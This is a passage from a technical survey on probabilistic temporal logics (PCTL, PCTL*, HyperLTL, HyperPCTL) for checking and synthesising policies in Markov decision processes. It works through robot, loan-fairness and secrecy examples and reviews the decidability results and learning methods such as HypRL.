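Here a is a label on states, such as "charger"; ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". X Φ means that Φ is true at the next step. Φ₁ U Φ₂ means that Φ₂ is true at some point and Φ₁ is true at every step before it, and U≤k adds that this takes at most k steps. P≥p [φ] is true in a state if the trajectories from that state satisfy φ with probability at least p. The comparison can also be ≤, < or >. F and G again mean "eventually" and "always", and F Φ is short for true U Φ.

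Suppose Alice wants the robot always to have a good chance of recharging soon:

P≥1 [ G P≥0.9 [ F≤10 charger ] ]

This formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- F≤10 charger is true of a trajectory that reaches a charger within 10 steps.
- P≥0.9 [ … ] is true in a state from which the robot has at least a 90% chance of doing so.
- G requires that to be true at every moment of a trajectory.
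- P≥1 requires trajectories of this kind to have probability 1.

A formula is true or false in the Markov chain that a policy produces. If the policy has memory, each state of the chain is an entire history, so the same room can satisfy a formula on one visit and not on the next.

In PCTL, each temporal operator (X, U, F or G) has to come directly after a P. PCTL* drops this rule, so it also includes formulas such as P≥0.9 [ G F≤10 charger ], where F comes directly after G.

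### Checking one policy

Suppose a building has a charger, a hall and a yard. From the charger or the yard, the robot always moves to the hall. From the hall, it can head for the charger, which it reaches with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays in the hall, or it can deliver a parcel to the yard, which always succeeds. Its policy is to head for the charger 90% of the time and deliver 10% of the time. To keep the numbers small, Alice's limit is 3 steps instead of 10.

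Model checking starts with the innermost formula. Let xₖ be the chance of reaching the charger within k steps. Then

xₖ(hall) = 0.9 × [0.9 + 0.1 xₖ₋₁(hall)] + 0.1 xₖ₋₁(yard)

xₖ(yard) = xₖ₋₁(hall)

| Steps allowed | From the charger | From the hall | From the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.883 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.883 |

With 3 steps, the inner formula is true at the charger and in the hall but false in the yard. The checker treats "inner formula true" as an ordinary label, then evaluates the outer formula. The robot is certain to visit the yard eventually, so the probability that the label holds forever is 0, and the whole formula is false.

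Alice might ask only that the inner formula hold for the next three steps with probability at least 0.85. Starting from the charger, the robot reaches the yard within three steps with probability 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109. The inner formula therefore holds for all three steps with probability 0.891, so this weaker requirement is true.

If the robot delivers only 5% of the time, its chance of reaching the charger within 3 steps is 0.987 from the hall and 0.936 from the yard, so the original formula is true.

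The robot's building also illustrates the difference between PCTL and PCTL*. Suppose the robot always heads for the charger. Whenever it is in the hall, its chance of getting there within 3 steps is at least 0.999, so Alice's formula is true. But each time it arrives in the hall, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing three times in a row. Over an infinite run this is certain to happen eventually, so G F≤3 charger has probability 0. A designer who confuses the two formulas either demands something impossible or allows occasional failures without realising it.

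### Checking every policy and finding one

If an MDP's policy is not fixed, one can ask whether every policy satisfies the formula or whether at least one does. The second question is the synthesis problem, and a useful answer includes a policy that satisfies the formula.

When a formula has a single probability operator, the two questions need almost the same calculation. From the hall, the chance of reaching the charger within 3 steps ranges from 0, if the robot always delivers, to 0.999, if it always heads for the charger. The maximum is above 0.9, so some policy satisfies P≥0.9 [ F≤3 charger ], but the minimum is below 0.9, so not every policy does. Calculating the maximum also produces a policy that satisfies the formula.

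Engineers commonly obtain controllers from a model checker in this way. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues describe the procedure as modelling the system as an MDP, writing the property in a logic such as PCTL, and running the checker, which returns an optimal policy. PRISM and Storm are widely used checkers of this kind. *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2013) surveys techniques for both questions. *Control of Markov Decision Processes from PCTL specifications* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2011) adapts PCTL model checking to find policies that maximise the probability of satisfying a specification, and applies the method to a mobile robot in an indoor-like environment. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian and colleagues, 2012) models a robot with unreliable sensors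 and motors as an MDP and translates its task into a PCTL formula.

Nested operators separate the two problems. When a model checker evaluates a formula on an MDP directly, each probability operator may refer to a different policy, as Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022) point out in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*. Synthesis needs one policy that makes every operator true at once. Suppose the robot starts in the hall, and the formula is

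P≥1 [ G ( ¬charger ∧ P≥0.9 [ F≤3 charger ] ) ]

No policy can satisfy this, because the robot would have to avoid the charger forever while always having a 90% chance of reaching it. Working outward from the inner formula, with the best policy for each operator, gives a different answer. The inner formula is true in the hall and the yard, because the robot could head for the charger from either. The outer formula is also true, because the robot could stay in those two rooms by continuing to deliver. The whole formula therefore appears satisfiable, but only because the calculation used two incompatible policies. It shows only that the robot can avoid the charger forever while remaining able to reach it, which is a modal requirement.

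The set of target states is known in advance when a formula has one operator, but when operators are nested, the outer formula's targets are the states where the inner formula is true, and these depend on the policy that the algorithm is still looking for. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL∗ Constraints* (2017) gives this as the reason its method needs extra steps for nested operators. The method's user also has to supply the form of the policy's memory in advance.

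### Which formulas reduce to a reward

If a formula has one probability operator, finding a policy for it amounts to maximising or minimising the probability of reaching some set of states. For P≥p [ F a ], the designer can give a reward only on the first visit to a state labelled a, as with a chance constraint on reaching a state. For Φ₁ U Φ₂, the run also ends if Φ₁ fails before Φ₂ holds. A step limit requires a step counter in the state. For more complicated path formulas, the state has to include the state of an automaton, a small machine that reads the trajectory and tracks how much of the formula is still unmet. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) lists several learning methods that combine an MDP with such an automaton.

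In all these cases, if any policy satisfies the formula, the policy that maximises the reward does too. But the reward doesn't separate the policies that satisfy the formula from those that fail it, because the formula sets a threshold on a probability. In the scheme of Subramani and colleagues, a PCTL formula is a function of the distribution of trajectories, so it belongs with the outer objectives.

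Some nested formulas also reduce to rewards. Suppose Alice wants the robot to reach the yard and, once there, to have at least a 95% chance of reaching the charger within 3 steps:

P≥1 [ F ( yard ∧ P≥0.95 [ F≤3 charger ] ) ]

The best chance of reaching the charger from the yard is 0.99, so the yard qualifies as a target. The robot can maximise its chance of getting to the yard, then switch to the policy that is best for reaching the charger. Choosing the best policy for each operator, from the innermost outward, is correct here because the inner requirement starts only when the outer one is complete. The robot only has to remember whether it has been to the yard.

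Some other nested formulas are equivalent to formulas with one P operator. P≥1 [ G P≥1 [ F charger ] ] means the same as P≥1 [ G F charger ], which requires the robot to return to the charger infinitely often with probability 1. Replacing the inner 1 with 0.9 makes no difference. If the chance of eventually reaching the charger never falls below 0.9, no matter how many attempts have failed, the robot is certain to reach it. The 0.9 in Alice's formula matters only because it has a step limit.

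This reduction doesn't work with the step limit. The requirement applies again at every step, so what the robot does to satisfy it now must be compatible with what it will do to satisfy it later.

### Memory and randomisation

Suppose Alice keeps the 3-step charger formula and adds P≥1 [ F yard ], which requires the robot to make a delivery at some point. No deterministic memoryless policy satisfies both. If the robot always heads for the charger from the hall, it never delivers, and if it always delivers, it never recharges.

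Randomisation is one solution. Delivering 5% of the time satisfies both formulas, but delivering 10% of the time doesn't, because the chance from the yard is then too low. Another solution is to use memory. If the robot delivers once after each visit to the charger and then heads back, it needs three steps to go from the hall to the yard, back to the hall and on to the charger. The last step succeeds with probability 0.9, which is just enough.

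Memory can't always replace randomisation. If each action leads to one room with certainty, no deterministic policy, even with memory, can satisfy a formula that requires a nonzero chance of moving to each of two rooms next. According to Kučera and Stražovský, the distinction between the types of policy comes from Baier, Größer and colleagues (2004), in *Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. *On the Markovian Randomized Strategy of Controller* argues for randomised policies without memory because a random number generator can be cheaper than memory in an embedded system.

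A formula can require irrational probabilities. In *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006) construct a formula that requires the probabilities x, y and z of three choices to satisfy xy = yz = zx = 1/2. The only solution is x = y = z = 1/√2, or about 0.707, which is irrational, so no memoryless policy with only rational probabilities satisfies the formula.

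Some formulas require an unlimited amount of memory. Another of Brázdil and colleagues' examples amounts to a game in which an agent gains a point with probability 3/4 in each round and loses one with probability 1/4. It can also choose a dangerous round, in which it again gains a point with probability 3/4 but otherwise stops for good. The formula is

P>0 [ G ( ¬stop ∧ P>0 [ F stop ] ) ]

The agent must have some chance of never stopping, and throughout such a run it must still have some chance of stopping later. It can meet both requirements by playing the dangerous round only when its score is 0. The score tends to rise, so the agent has a 2/3 probability of never stopping, but a losing streak long enough to return the score to 0 always remains possible.

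The score has no upper limit, so the agent needs an unlimited counter. With finite memory, whenever stopping is still possible, the chance of stopping within some fixed number of rounds is at least some positive ε. The agent is then certain either to stop eventually or to reach a point after which it can't. A designer probably wouldn't want this requirement, but its formula is short and uses no probability bound other than 0.

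### How hard it is to find a policy

| Policies allowed | Does one satisfy a given PCTL formula? |
|---|---|
| Memoryless and deterministic | NP-complete |
| Memoryless, possibly randomised | Decidable in exponential time |
| Finite memory of any size | Undecidable |
| Unlimited memory | Undecidable |

Brázdil and colleagues credit the first result to Baier and colleagues. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and one can check each in polynomial time, but 20 states with two actions each already give more than a million policies. Baier and colleagues left the problem open for other types of policy, including whether any algorithm could solve it.

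Kučera and Stražovský showed how to decide whether a suitable memoryless randomised policy exists, even though there are infinitely many such policies. They translate the question into a statement about real numbers, with a variable for each action probability. For each state and each part of the formula, they add a variable that is 1 if that part is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The statement requires these values to be consistent with the probabilities that the policy produces. Alfred Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide all such statements about real numbers, and deciding the type used here takes exponential time.

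The equations for reaching a target may have several solutions. If a robot waits in the hall forever, the only equation for its chance z of reaching the charger is z = z, which every probability satisfies. The right value is the smallest solution, 0, so the statement must add that no other solution is smaller.

Brázdil and colleagues cite this work for a better bound, PSPACE, when no opponent makes any of the choices. Bordais and colleagues correctly object that the cited proof establishes only exponential time, but the PSPACE bound still looks sound. If one first guesses which actions have positive probability, one can tell which states can't reach the target and set their chances of reaching it to 0. The equations then have a single solution, which removes the complication. Brázdil and colleagues also show that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is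 at most a given whole number, and the exact difficulty of that problem is a long-standing open question.

For policies with memory, they prove that no algorithm can give the right answer for every MDP and formula. As in the proof for percentile queries, the agent's choices represent the steps of a simple computer with two counters. This proof adds a way to use a formula to check that the agent reports the counters correctly.

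Suppose the agent has to report the same number twice, first as I and then as J. It reports a number by how many times it makes a certain choice, and each repetition comes after a coin toss. The MDP converts the reports into two probabilities, and the chance of reaching a labelled state is their sum:

[1/4 + 1/2^(I+4)] + [1/4 − 1/2^(J+4)]

If both reports are 3, the sum is 1/4 + 1/128 + 1/4 − 1/128 = 1/2, but if the reports differ, the sum isn't 1/2. A formula that requires a probability of exactly 1/2 therefore forces the reports to be equal. Similar formulas check that a counter has gone up or down by one, and an outer "always" applies the checks at every step. Some policy then satisfies the whole formula exactly when the computer has a run that returns to its first instruction infinitely often. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a run exists.

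*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) calls this problem undecidable in its introduction but lists its decidability as unknown in a table. The introduction is correct, because Brázdil and colleagues' formulas use only "eventually" and "always" with probability bounds, all of which belong to PCTL.

The undecidability result also means that no algorithm can convert every MDP and PCTL formula into a finite MDP with an ordinary reward whose best return shows whether a suitable policy exists. An algorithm can solve any finite MDP with an ordinary reward, so combining it with such a conversion would decide an undecidable problem. For many individual formulas, though, it is possible to construct a finite enlarged state and a reward.

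A tiny error in the transition probabilities can make a formula with an exact bound of 1/2 false. Kučera and Stražovský note that engineers often estimate these probabilities from data. They therefore also look for policies that still satisfy the formula if every transition probability changes by up to ε, and show how to approximate the largest achievable ε. The robot that delivers once per charge would fail this test for any positive ε, since its chance is exactly 0.9. If it always headed for the charger, it would satisfy the charger formula by a wide margin.

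### Decidable fragments and recent work

The problem becomes easier in the fragment where all bounds are 0 or 1. Brázdil and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for deterministic policies with memory when the formula uses only "eventually with probability 1", "eventually with positive probability" and "always with probability 1". They left open the rest of the fragment, which includes the formula that needs a counter. Bordais and colleagues report that the whole fragment is now known to be decidable in exponential time for such policies. *Strategy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes and Branching-Time Logics* (Brázdil and Forejt, 2007) identifies another exponential-time fragment, within an extension of PCTL* with bounds of 0 and 1.

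Bordais and colleagues study formulas that require a condition with a step limit to hold at every moment, such as a 95% chance of reaching a good state within 5 steps. Alice's charger formula has the same form. For deterministic policies with memory, their algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that any algorithm needs at least exponential time in the worst case. If policies may also randomise, the problem is undecidable for their whole class of formulas, which also allows comparisons between probabilities. For the part of the class that contains Alice's formula, a procedure can confirm that no suitable policy exists, but it may run forever if one does.

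Ohlmann and colleagues allow nested bounds without a step limit, but only for requirements about avoiding things. In their fragment, Alice could require that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot's chance of never entering the cellar is always at least 0.95, but she couldn't require the robot to reach the charger. They convert the formula into linear inequalities that each transition in an enlarged MDP must satisfy. For example, a robot that needs a 0.95 chance now can move to either of two equally likely states with chances of 1 and 0.9, because these average 0.95. Their algorithm finds a policy whenever one could satisfy the formula with some margin on every bound. It takes the transition probabilities as given, so it is a planning method.

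Work on learning such policies in unknown environments is at an earlier stage. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) constrains policy improvement with a PCTL formula, and counts a policy as feasible if the formula is true in the Markov chain that the policy produces. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) addresses the simpler goal of reaching a target, and seeks a guarantee that learning approaches the best policy in the long run.

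A learner also has to estimate the probabilities that the formula limits. If the robot's true chance of reaching the charger is 0.9, an estimate from 10,000 attempts has a standard error of 0.003. More attempts reduce the error, but no finite number of attempts can distinguish a true value of 0.9, which satisfies Alice's formula, from a very slightly lower one that violates it.

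## Fairness and secrecy as properties of sets of trajectories

Suppose Bob decides on loan applications. Alice wants him to approve two groups of applicants equally often, and she doesn't want his decisions to reveal anything about their medical records. A single run, with one applicant and one decision, can't show bias or a leak because both depend on what Bob does in other runs. PCTL can limit the probability of a kind of trajectory, but it compares each probability with a fixed number, while Alice needs to compare probabilities, or whole trajectories, with each other.

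### Conditions on a whole set

"Bob never enters the cellar" defines a set of allowed trajectories, and a policy satisfies it if every trajectory the policy can produce is in that set. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term hyperproperty for a more general kind of requirement, which *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) describes as a set of allowed sets of trajectories. A policy satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all trajectories it can produce is one of the allowed sets.

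Linear temporal logic describes one trajectory at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended it to HyperLTL, which adds the quantifiers ∀τ ("for every trajectory τ") and ∃τ ("for some trajectory τ"). A formula can use several of these and then compare the trajectories step by step. A basic secrecy requirement is noninterference, which in a system without chance is

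∀τ₁ ∀τ₂. [G in(τ₁) = in(τ₂)] → [G out(τ₁) = out(τ₂)]

Here "in" stands for the public inputs, "out" for the public outputs, and G again means "always". If two runs have the same public inputs, they must have the same public outputs, whatever secrets Bob knows in each.

No single trajectory can violate this formula, because any trajectory has the same outputs as itself. Suppose Bob knows a secret bit and publishes a bit. A trajectory with secret 0 and output 0 reveals nothing about the secret if Bob always publishes 0, and the same is true of a trajectory with secret 1 and output 1 if he always publishes 1. But a policy that can produce both of these trajectories, and no others, reveals the secret.

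### One secret bit

Let the secret be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Bob publish a bit that matches it with probability q, whichever value the secret has. At q = 1/2 the published bit is a fair coin toss, so it reveals nothing about the secret. The bit reveals the secret at q = 1, and also at q = 0, because an observer who knows the policy can flip it.

The noninterference formula rejects the coin toss, because two runs with the same inputs can have different outputs. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) describes a weaker condition that allows randomness: for any trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, there must be a trajectory τ₃ with the public inputs and outputs of τ₁ and the secret inputs of τ₂. The coin toss passes because every combination of secret and output can occur. Copying the secret fails because secret 1 never occurs with output 0.

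But q = 0.99 also passes, because it makes the same four combinations possible as q = 1/2, and HyperLTL does not account for their probabilities. An observer who guesses that the secret equals the published bit would be right 99% of the time.

An ordinary reward takes account of probabilities but can't express secrecy either. Let M be the average reward for the two matching combinations and N the average for the two mismatches. Then

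J = qM + (1 − q)N.

The best choice is q = 1 if M is greater than N, and q = 0 if N is greater. If they are equal, every q ties, including q = 0 and q = 1, which reveal everything, so no choice of M and N makes q = 1/2 the unique best choice.

Alice can make a secret-keeping policy optimal by giving Bob a reward of 1 for publishing 0, so that he always publishes 0. But this reward gives the coin toss and copying the same expected return of 1/2, although only copying reveals the secret. Alice also can't use a reward to tell Bob that both deterministic policies that keep the secret, "always 0" and "always 1", are acceptable. As in the fish-and-meat problem, any reward that makes both optimal also makes "copy" and "reverse" optimal.

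An inner objective is also linear in q, but an outer objective can rank these policies correctly. One such objective is the negative of the mutual information between the secret and the published bit. The mutual information measures how much an observer learns about the secret, and it is 0 bits at q = 1/2, about 0.19 at q = 0.75 and 1 at q = 1. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies gradient-based policy learning to this general kind of secrecy.

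### Comparing probabilities

Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour introduced HyperPCTL in 2018 to compare probabilities in Markov chains, where the policy is already fixed. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extended HyperPCTL to MDPs by adding quantifiers over policies. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduced Probabilistic Hyper Logic (PHL), whose quantifiers range over policies and trajectories. Both logics can express secrecy requirements that involve probabilities.

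Let P(φ | π, s) be the probability that policy π, starting from s, produces a trajectory that satisfies φ. If s₀ and s₁ are the starting states with secret 0 and secret 1, Alice's secrecy requirement is

P(F publish-1 | π, s₀) = P(F publish-1 | π, s₁).

Demographic parity, a common measure of fairness between groups, has the same form. It requires approval rates for groups A and B to differ by at most ε:

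|P(F loan | π, A) − P(F loan | π, B)| ≤ ε

This compares two expectations, so Alice can write it as a pair of limits in a constrained MDP. Suppose 80% of applicants are in group A and 20% in group B. She counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 for each loan to group A and −1/0.2 = −5 for each loan to group B. If Bob approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the expected count per applicant is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the difference between the approval rates. She requires this expected count to stay between −ε and ε.

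Equal approval rates among applicants who would repay also fit this form, provided that Bob's decisions don't affect who would repay. Each rate is then an expectation divided by a fixed number. Equal repayment rates among borrowers are harder to handle, because Bob's policy determines how many borrowers there are. Each rate is a ratio of two expectations that both depend on the policy, so requiring the rates to be equal isn't a linear constraint.

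Alice may also want Bob to treat similar people similarly, whatever their groups. If d(s, s′) measures how much two applicants differ, she can require

∀s ∀s′. d(s, s′) ≤ δ → |P(F loan | π, s) − P(F loan | π, s′)| ≤ ε.

Each comparison still needs only two expectations, but there may be many comparisons. With 10,000 kinds of applicant, there are about 50 million pairs to check for similarity.

A limit on how far apart two applicants' waiting times can be, unlike these measures, requires comparing two trajectories step by step. Suppose Bob answers every applicant on day 1 or day 10, with equal probability. All applicants have the same approval rate and the same expected wait of 5.5 days. But if two apply on the same day and Bob deals with them independently, half the time one waits nine days longer than the other. Alice can forbid this by limiting the probability of a large gap between two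 runs that start together.

### Running copies side by side

The standard way to evaluate such a condition is self-composition, which turns several runs of one MDP into a single run of a larger one. Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, define it for m copies. A state of the larger MDP lists the states of all the copies, an action lists their actions, and the probability of a joint transition is the product

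P(s₁, a₁, s₁′) × … × P(sₘ, aₘ, sₘ′).

A requirement that compares trajectories becomes an ordinary temporal formula about one joint trajectory through several copies of the system. Two copies of a building with five rooms have 25 joint states, and three copies have 125.

Evaluating a given policy on the larger MDP is straightforward, but finding a good one is harder. Suppose a guard patrols the left or right side of a building each night. Alice wants him to be unpredictable, so she wants his choices on two independent nights to differ as often as possible. If he goes left with probability q, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2.

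Self-composition gives a reward of 1 when the two copies choose different sides. If each copy can have its own policy, one can always go left and the other always right, for a score of 1. If they share a policy but can coordinate, a single coin toss can send one left and the other right, which also scores 1. Alice has one guard whose nights are independent, so she can't achieve either result. The copies must therefore use the same policy, and each must act only on what has happened in its own run.

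This rule applies when the trajectories represent different runs of one agent. If they represent different agents, each can have its own policy. PHyperLTL, a logic from Pontiggia and colleagues, lets the designer specify which copies share a policy and prevents any copy from observing another. In their example, two robots on a four-by-four grid must both reach a target, but the second robot must arrive first. Every move has a 10% chance of slipping to the right of the intended direction. The first robot can't see the second's progress, so under the best policy it takes a detour to give the second more time, unless one of its own slips has already delayed it.

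### What an algorithm can decide

When copies can't observe each other, planning backwards from joint states no longer works, because one copy's best action depends on another copy's state, which the first copy doesn't know. Pontiggia and colleagues prove that finding policies for their logic is undecidable. They also show that planning for several agents over an infinite horizon is undecidable even if each agent can fully observe its own state.

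The synthesis algorithm first finds the best policy for the joint MDP, ignoring the limits on what each copy can observe. It then tries to split this policy into separate ones. If it can't, it excludes the policy from the search and continues.

According to Ábrahám and colleagues, checking HyperPCTL on an MDP is also undecidable in general if policies may randomise and use memory, but becomes decidable if policies are deterministic and have no memory. Checking PHL is undecidable in general too, but Dimitrova and colleagues provide methods that can prove or refute formulas in a fragment of it.

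Another problem is to decide whether any set of trajectories satisfies a formula. A designer can use the answer to check whether her requirements contradict each other. *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ¹₁-complete* (2021) shows that, for HyperLTL, this problem is far harder than deciding whether a computer program eventually stops.

Requirements that only compare probabilities are much easier. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, reduce them to ordinary expected rewards. To find a policy that reaches targets A and B with equal probability, their method works as follows:

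1. Enlarge the state to record which targets the run has already reached.
2. Give a reward of 1 for first reaching A and −1 for first reaching B, so that the expected total is the difference between the two probabilities.
3. Find the policies with the largest and smallest expected totals.
4. If 0 lies between these totals, choose one of the two policies at random at the start, with the probability that makes the average 0.

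For example, if the extremes are 0.1 and −0.3, choosing the first policy with probability 3/4 gives 0.075 − 0.075 = 0. The method doesn't need self-composition, because each probability can be computed separately. A single comparison of two such probabilities takes polynomial time, but several comparisons at once can be much harder, especially if they require probabilities to differ by at least some minimum amount.

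When the two probabilities belong to different starting states, as with two groups of applicants, a policy with memory can depend on the starting state. Bob can therefore use a different rule for each group while following a single policy. That is acceptable if Alice only wants equal approval rates. If Bob isn't allowed to consider the group, the model must make it unobservable to him, and Gerlach and colleagues leave such partially observable models to future work.

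One of their test cases shows how comparing probabilities can reveal a fault that the usual specification misses. Processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens merge until only one is left. If one process is broken and never passes its token on, the ring still ends up with a single token with probability 1, so it meets the usual specification. But it fails the requirement that every process have the same probability of holding a token infinitely often.

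Gerlach and colleagues compared their tool with two others on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a limit of one hour per case. The largest cases each tool solved came from different problems:

| Tool | Policies it considers | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperProb | Deterministic, no memory | 423 | 51 minutes |
| HyperPAYNT | Deterministic, no memory | 60,012 | 18 minutes |
| Gerlach and colleagues' tool | All | 8,019,401 | 48 seconds |

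The older tools accept a wider range of formulas but restrict the policies they consider, which can change the answer. In one ten-state maze, an inequality between two probabilities held for every deterministic policy without memory but not for every policy. The largest case in the table was a check of whether a cleaner could affect a robot's chance of crossing a 200-by-200 grid. The new tool ran out of memory at about 27 million states.

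### Turning a formula into a reward

All of these methods require the transition probabilities, but HypRL, a learning method by Hsu and colleagues, doesn't. It takes a HyperLTL formula, assigns a policy to each trajectory variable, and trains the policies on joint runs.

In the main example, a firefighter drone must put out three fires on a three-by-three grid while a medical drone rescues two victims. The drones must stay within two cells of each other, and the medical drone mustn't enter a burning cell before the firefighter has been there. The formula has the form ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂. ψ, which means that for every trajectory of the firefighter there must be a suitable trajectory of the medical drone.

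HypRL first removes the "there exists" by Skolemization, a standard technique in logic. The requirement that some suitable τ₂ exist for each τ₁ becomes a requirement for a function f that produces it, with τ₂ = f(τ₁). The second policy learns to act as f.

It then replaces true and false with a number called robustness, which is positive if a condition holds and larger the wider the margin. "Distance is less than 3" becomes 3 minus the distance. "And" takes the minimum of two values, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

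For example, suppose the drones' distances from each other over three steps are 0, 2 and 2. "Always within two cells" has values of 3, 1 and 1, so its robustness is 1. If the medical drone's distances from a victim are 2, 1 and 1, "eventually reach the victim" has values of −1, 0 and 0, so its robustness is 0. The two conditions together have a robustness of 0. If the medical drone reaches the victim at the next step without leaving the firefighter's range, their combined robustness rises to 1.

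After each step, HypRL calculates the robustness of the joint run so far and uses it as the reward for a standard learning algorithm. Hsu and colleagues used these rules to derive the robustness functions for their experiments by hand.

### How well HypRL did

One set of experiments used four grid maps on which two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. The baseline was CQ-learning, in which agents at first learn separately and later take each other into account. Another version added a shield, a safety guard built in advance that prevents collisions. The table gives the average number of steps after 1,000 training episodes, with average collisions in brackets:

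| Map | CQ-learning | With shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 (0.19) | 17.4 (0.00) | 7.6 (0.25) |
| Pentagon | 36.5 (0.28) | 75.2 (0.00) | 11.9 (0.53) |
| SUNY | 12.0 (0.01) | 11.5 (0.00) | 12.5 (0.00) |
| MIT | 41.3 (0.20) | 33.5 (0.00) | 23.2 (0.00) |

HypRL produced much shorter routes on three maps. On two of those, it had more collisions on average than plain CQ-learning, though the standard errors are large. The formula forbids all collisions, so HypRL didn't reliably satisfy it.

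In the fire scenario, Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, trained on a hand-written reward. On the three-by-three grid, HypRL needed 19 steps to put out the fires and 144 to rescue the victims, while PPO needed 33 and 787. The firefighter's shortest route takes four moves, so neither came close to the best policy. On a five-by-five grid, HypRL needed 60 and 8,058 steps, while PPO needed 63 and failed to rescue the victims within 10,000. Hsu and colleagues also tried another hand-written reward, but left it out of the main comparison because it did worse on the small grid. On the large grid, a policy trained on that reward needed 31 and 7,058 steps, fewer than HypRL on both tasks.

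The results for Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem with two objectives, were also mixed. Hsu and colleagues split the task between one agent that collects treasure and another that tracks the time. After 500 training episodes with PPO, agents trained with HypRL took 72 steps to collect treasure worth 30, while those trained with the usual reward took 268. After 1,000 episodes, the HypRL agents took 184 steps and the others took 40.

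HypRL had a clearer advantage in a puzzle with dominoes that have a word on each half. The task is to arrange them so that the top halves and the bottom halves spell the same string. With six dominoes, three of the four hand-written rewards never led to a match, and HypRL found more matches than the fourth. No algorithm can solve this puzzle for every set of dominoes, but the experiment only required solutions for particular sets.

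Hsu and colleagues also tested a form of fairness. Two agents shared one resource, and the formula required both to keep using it while their totals stayed within 10 of each other. By the end of training, each agent received about 40 to 45 units per episode, out of a possible 50, with little difference between them. The hand-written rewards left larger gaps. Like the welfare objectives for several users, this is fairness between users within one joint run rather than parity between groups across runs, so a single joint run can violate it.

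### What the reward no longer guarantees

Hsu and colleagues state a theorem that the optimal network maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The proof treats higher expected robustness as equivalent to a higher probability of success, but a policy can have higher expected robustness and still succeed less often. Suppose a victim is eight cells from the start. One policy reaches the victim in 80% of runs, for a robustness of 1, and gets stuck at the start in the rest, for a robustness of −7, so its mean robustness is −0.6. Another policy always stops one cell short, for a robustness of 0, so it has the higher mean even though it never reaches the victim.

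The reward isn't Markov on the drones' positions either. Once the drones have been more than two cells apart, "always within two cells" stays false for the rest of the run, so the same positions can earn different rewards depending on the past. The Bellman equation in the proof assumes that this doesn't happen.

Skolemization also changes the problem, because the function f may depend on the whole of τ₁, including its end, whereas the learned policy can depend only on what has happened so far. Suppose one agent tosses a fair coin at the second step, and the formula requires another agent to have announced the result at the first step. Each result has a correct announcement, so the formula "for every τ₁ there is a suitable τ₂" is true. But a policy has to choose the announcement before the toss, so it is right only half the time.

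HypRL's most serious limitation for secrecy and fairness across runs is that it trains a separate policy for each trajectory and lets the policies coordinate. In the unpredictable guard example, it could score 1 by learning to send one copy left and the other right. Its case studies avoid this problem because their trajectories belong to different agents that are meant to cooperate.

*HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this. Its agents share information during training but afterwards act only on their own observations. The paper reports that the method outperformed the same learning algorithms used without a formula, in tests that included battles in the video game StarCraft II and a version of the fire scenario.

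HyPOLE samples several runs for each agent and checks the quantifiers on these samples. In one example with two runs each for a firefighter drone and a medical drone, three of the four possible pairs of runs satisfy the condition. If the formula requires every pair to satisfy it, the score is 0.75. If the formula requires only that each firefighter run satisfy it when paired with at least one medical run, the score is 1, because one medical run satisfies it with both firefighter runs.

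This makes "there exists" a weak requirement. If the medical drone succeeds in only 10% of its runs, a sample of 50 runs has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one success. HyPOLE also keeps a separate policy for each trajectory variable, whereas noninterference and demographic parity concern runs of the same policy.

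## What enlarging the state recovers

Defenders of scalar reward answer many of these examples by saying that the state was too small. If Bob's state includes what he had for lunch, a reward of 1 for a dinner that differs from lunch expresses Alice's fish-and-meat task.

Every inner objective over runs of bounded length has a Markov reward if the state is enlarged to contain the whole history. Let f be any function that scores a complete trajectory. As in an environment shaped like a tree, Alice can give zero reward until the last step, at time T, and then give a reward of f/γᵀ, so the expected return is E[f].

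Outer objectives generally have no equivalent Markov reward, however much the state records, because the expected return is still an average over trajectories. For example, a Markov reward still cannot encode the requirement that some trajectory have a probability of at least one half.

Adding more history to the state doesn't help with modal objectives either, since they depend on routes the agent never took. Objectives that compare runs need self-composition, which runs copies of the MDP side by side. The same policy must control every copy, choosing actions in each without access to the others' states, so the result isn't an ordinary MDP.

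Enlarging the state also gives the agent more policies. Bob had four deterministic policies for lunch and dinner. Once he can see what he had for lunch, he has eight, because he can plan a dinner for each possible lunch. If only Alice keeps the record, she can still score his days correctly, but he can't choose dinner based on what he had for lunch.

### Reward machines

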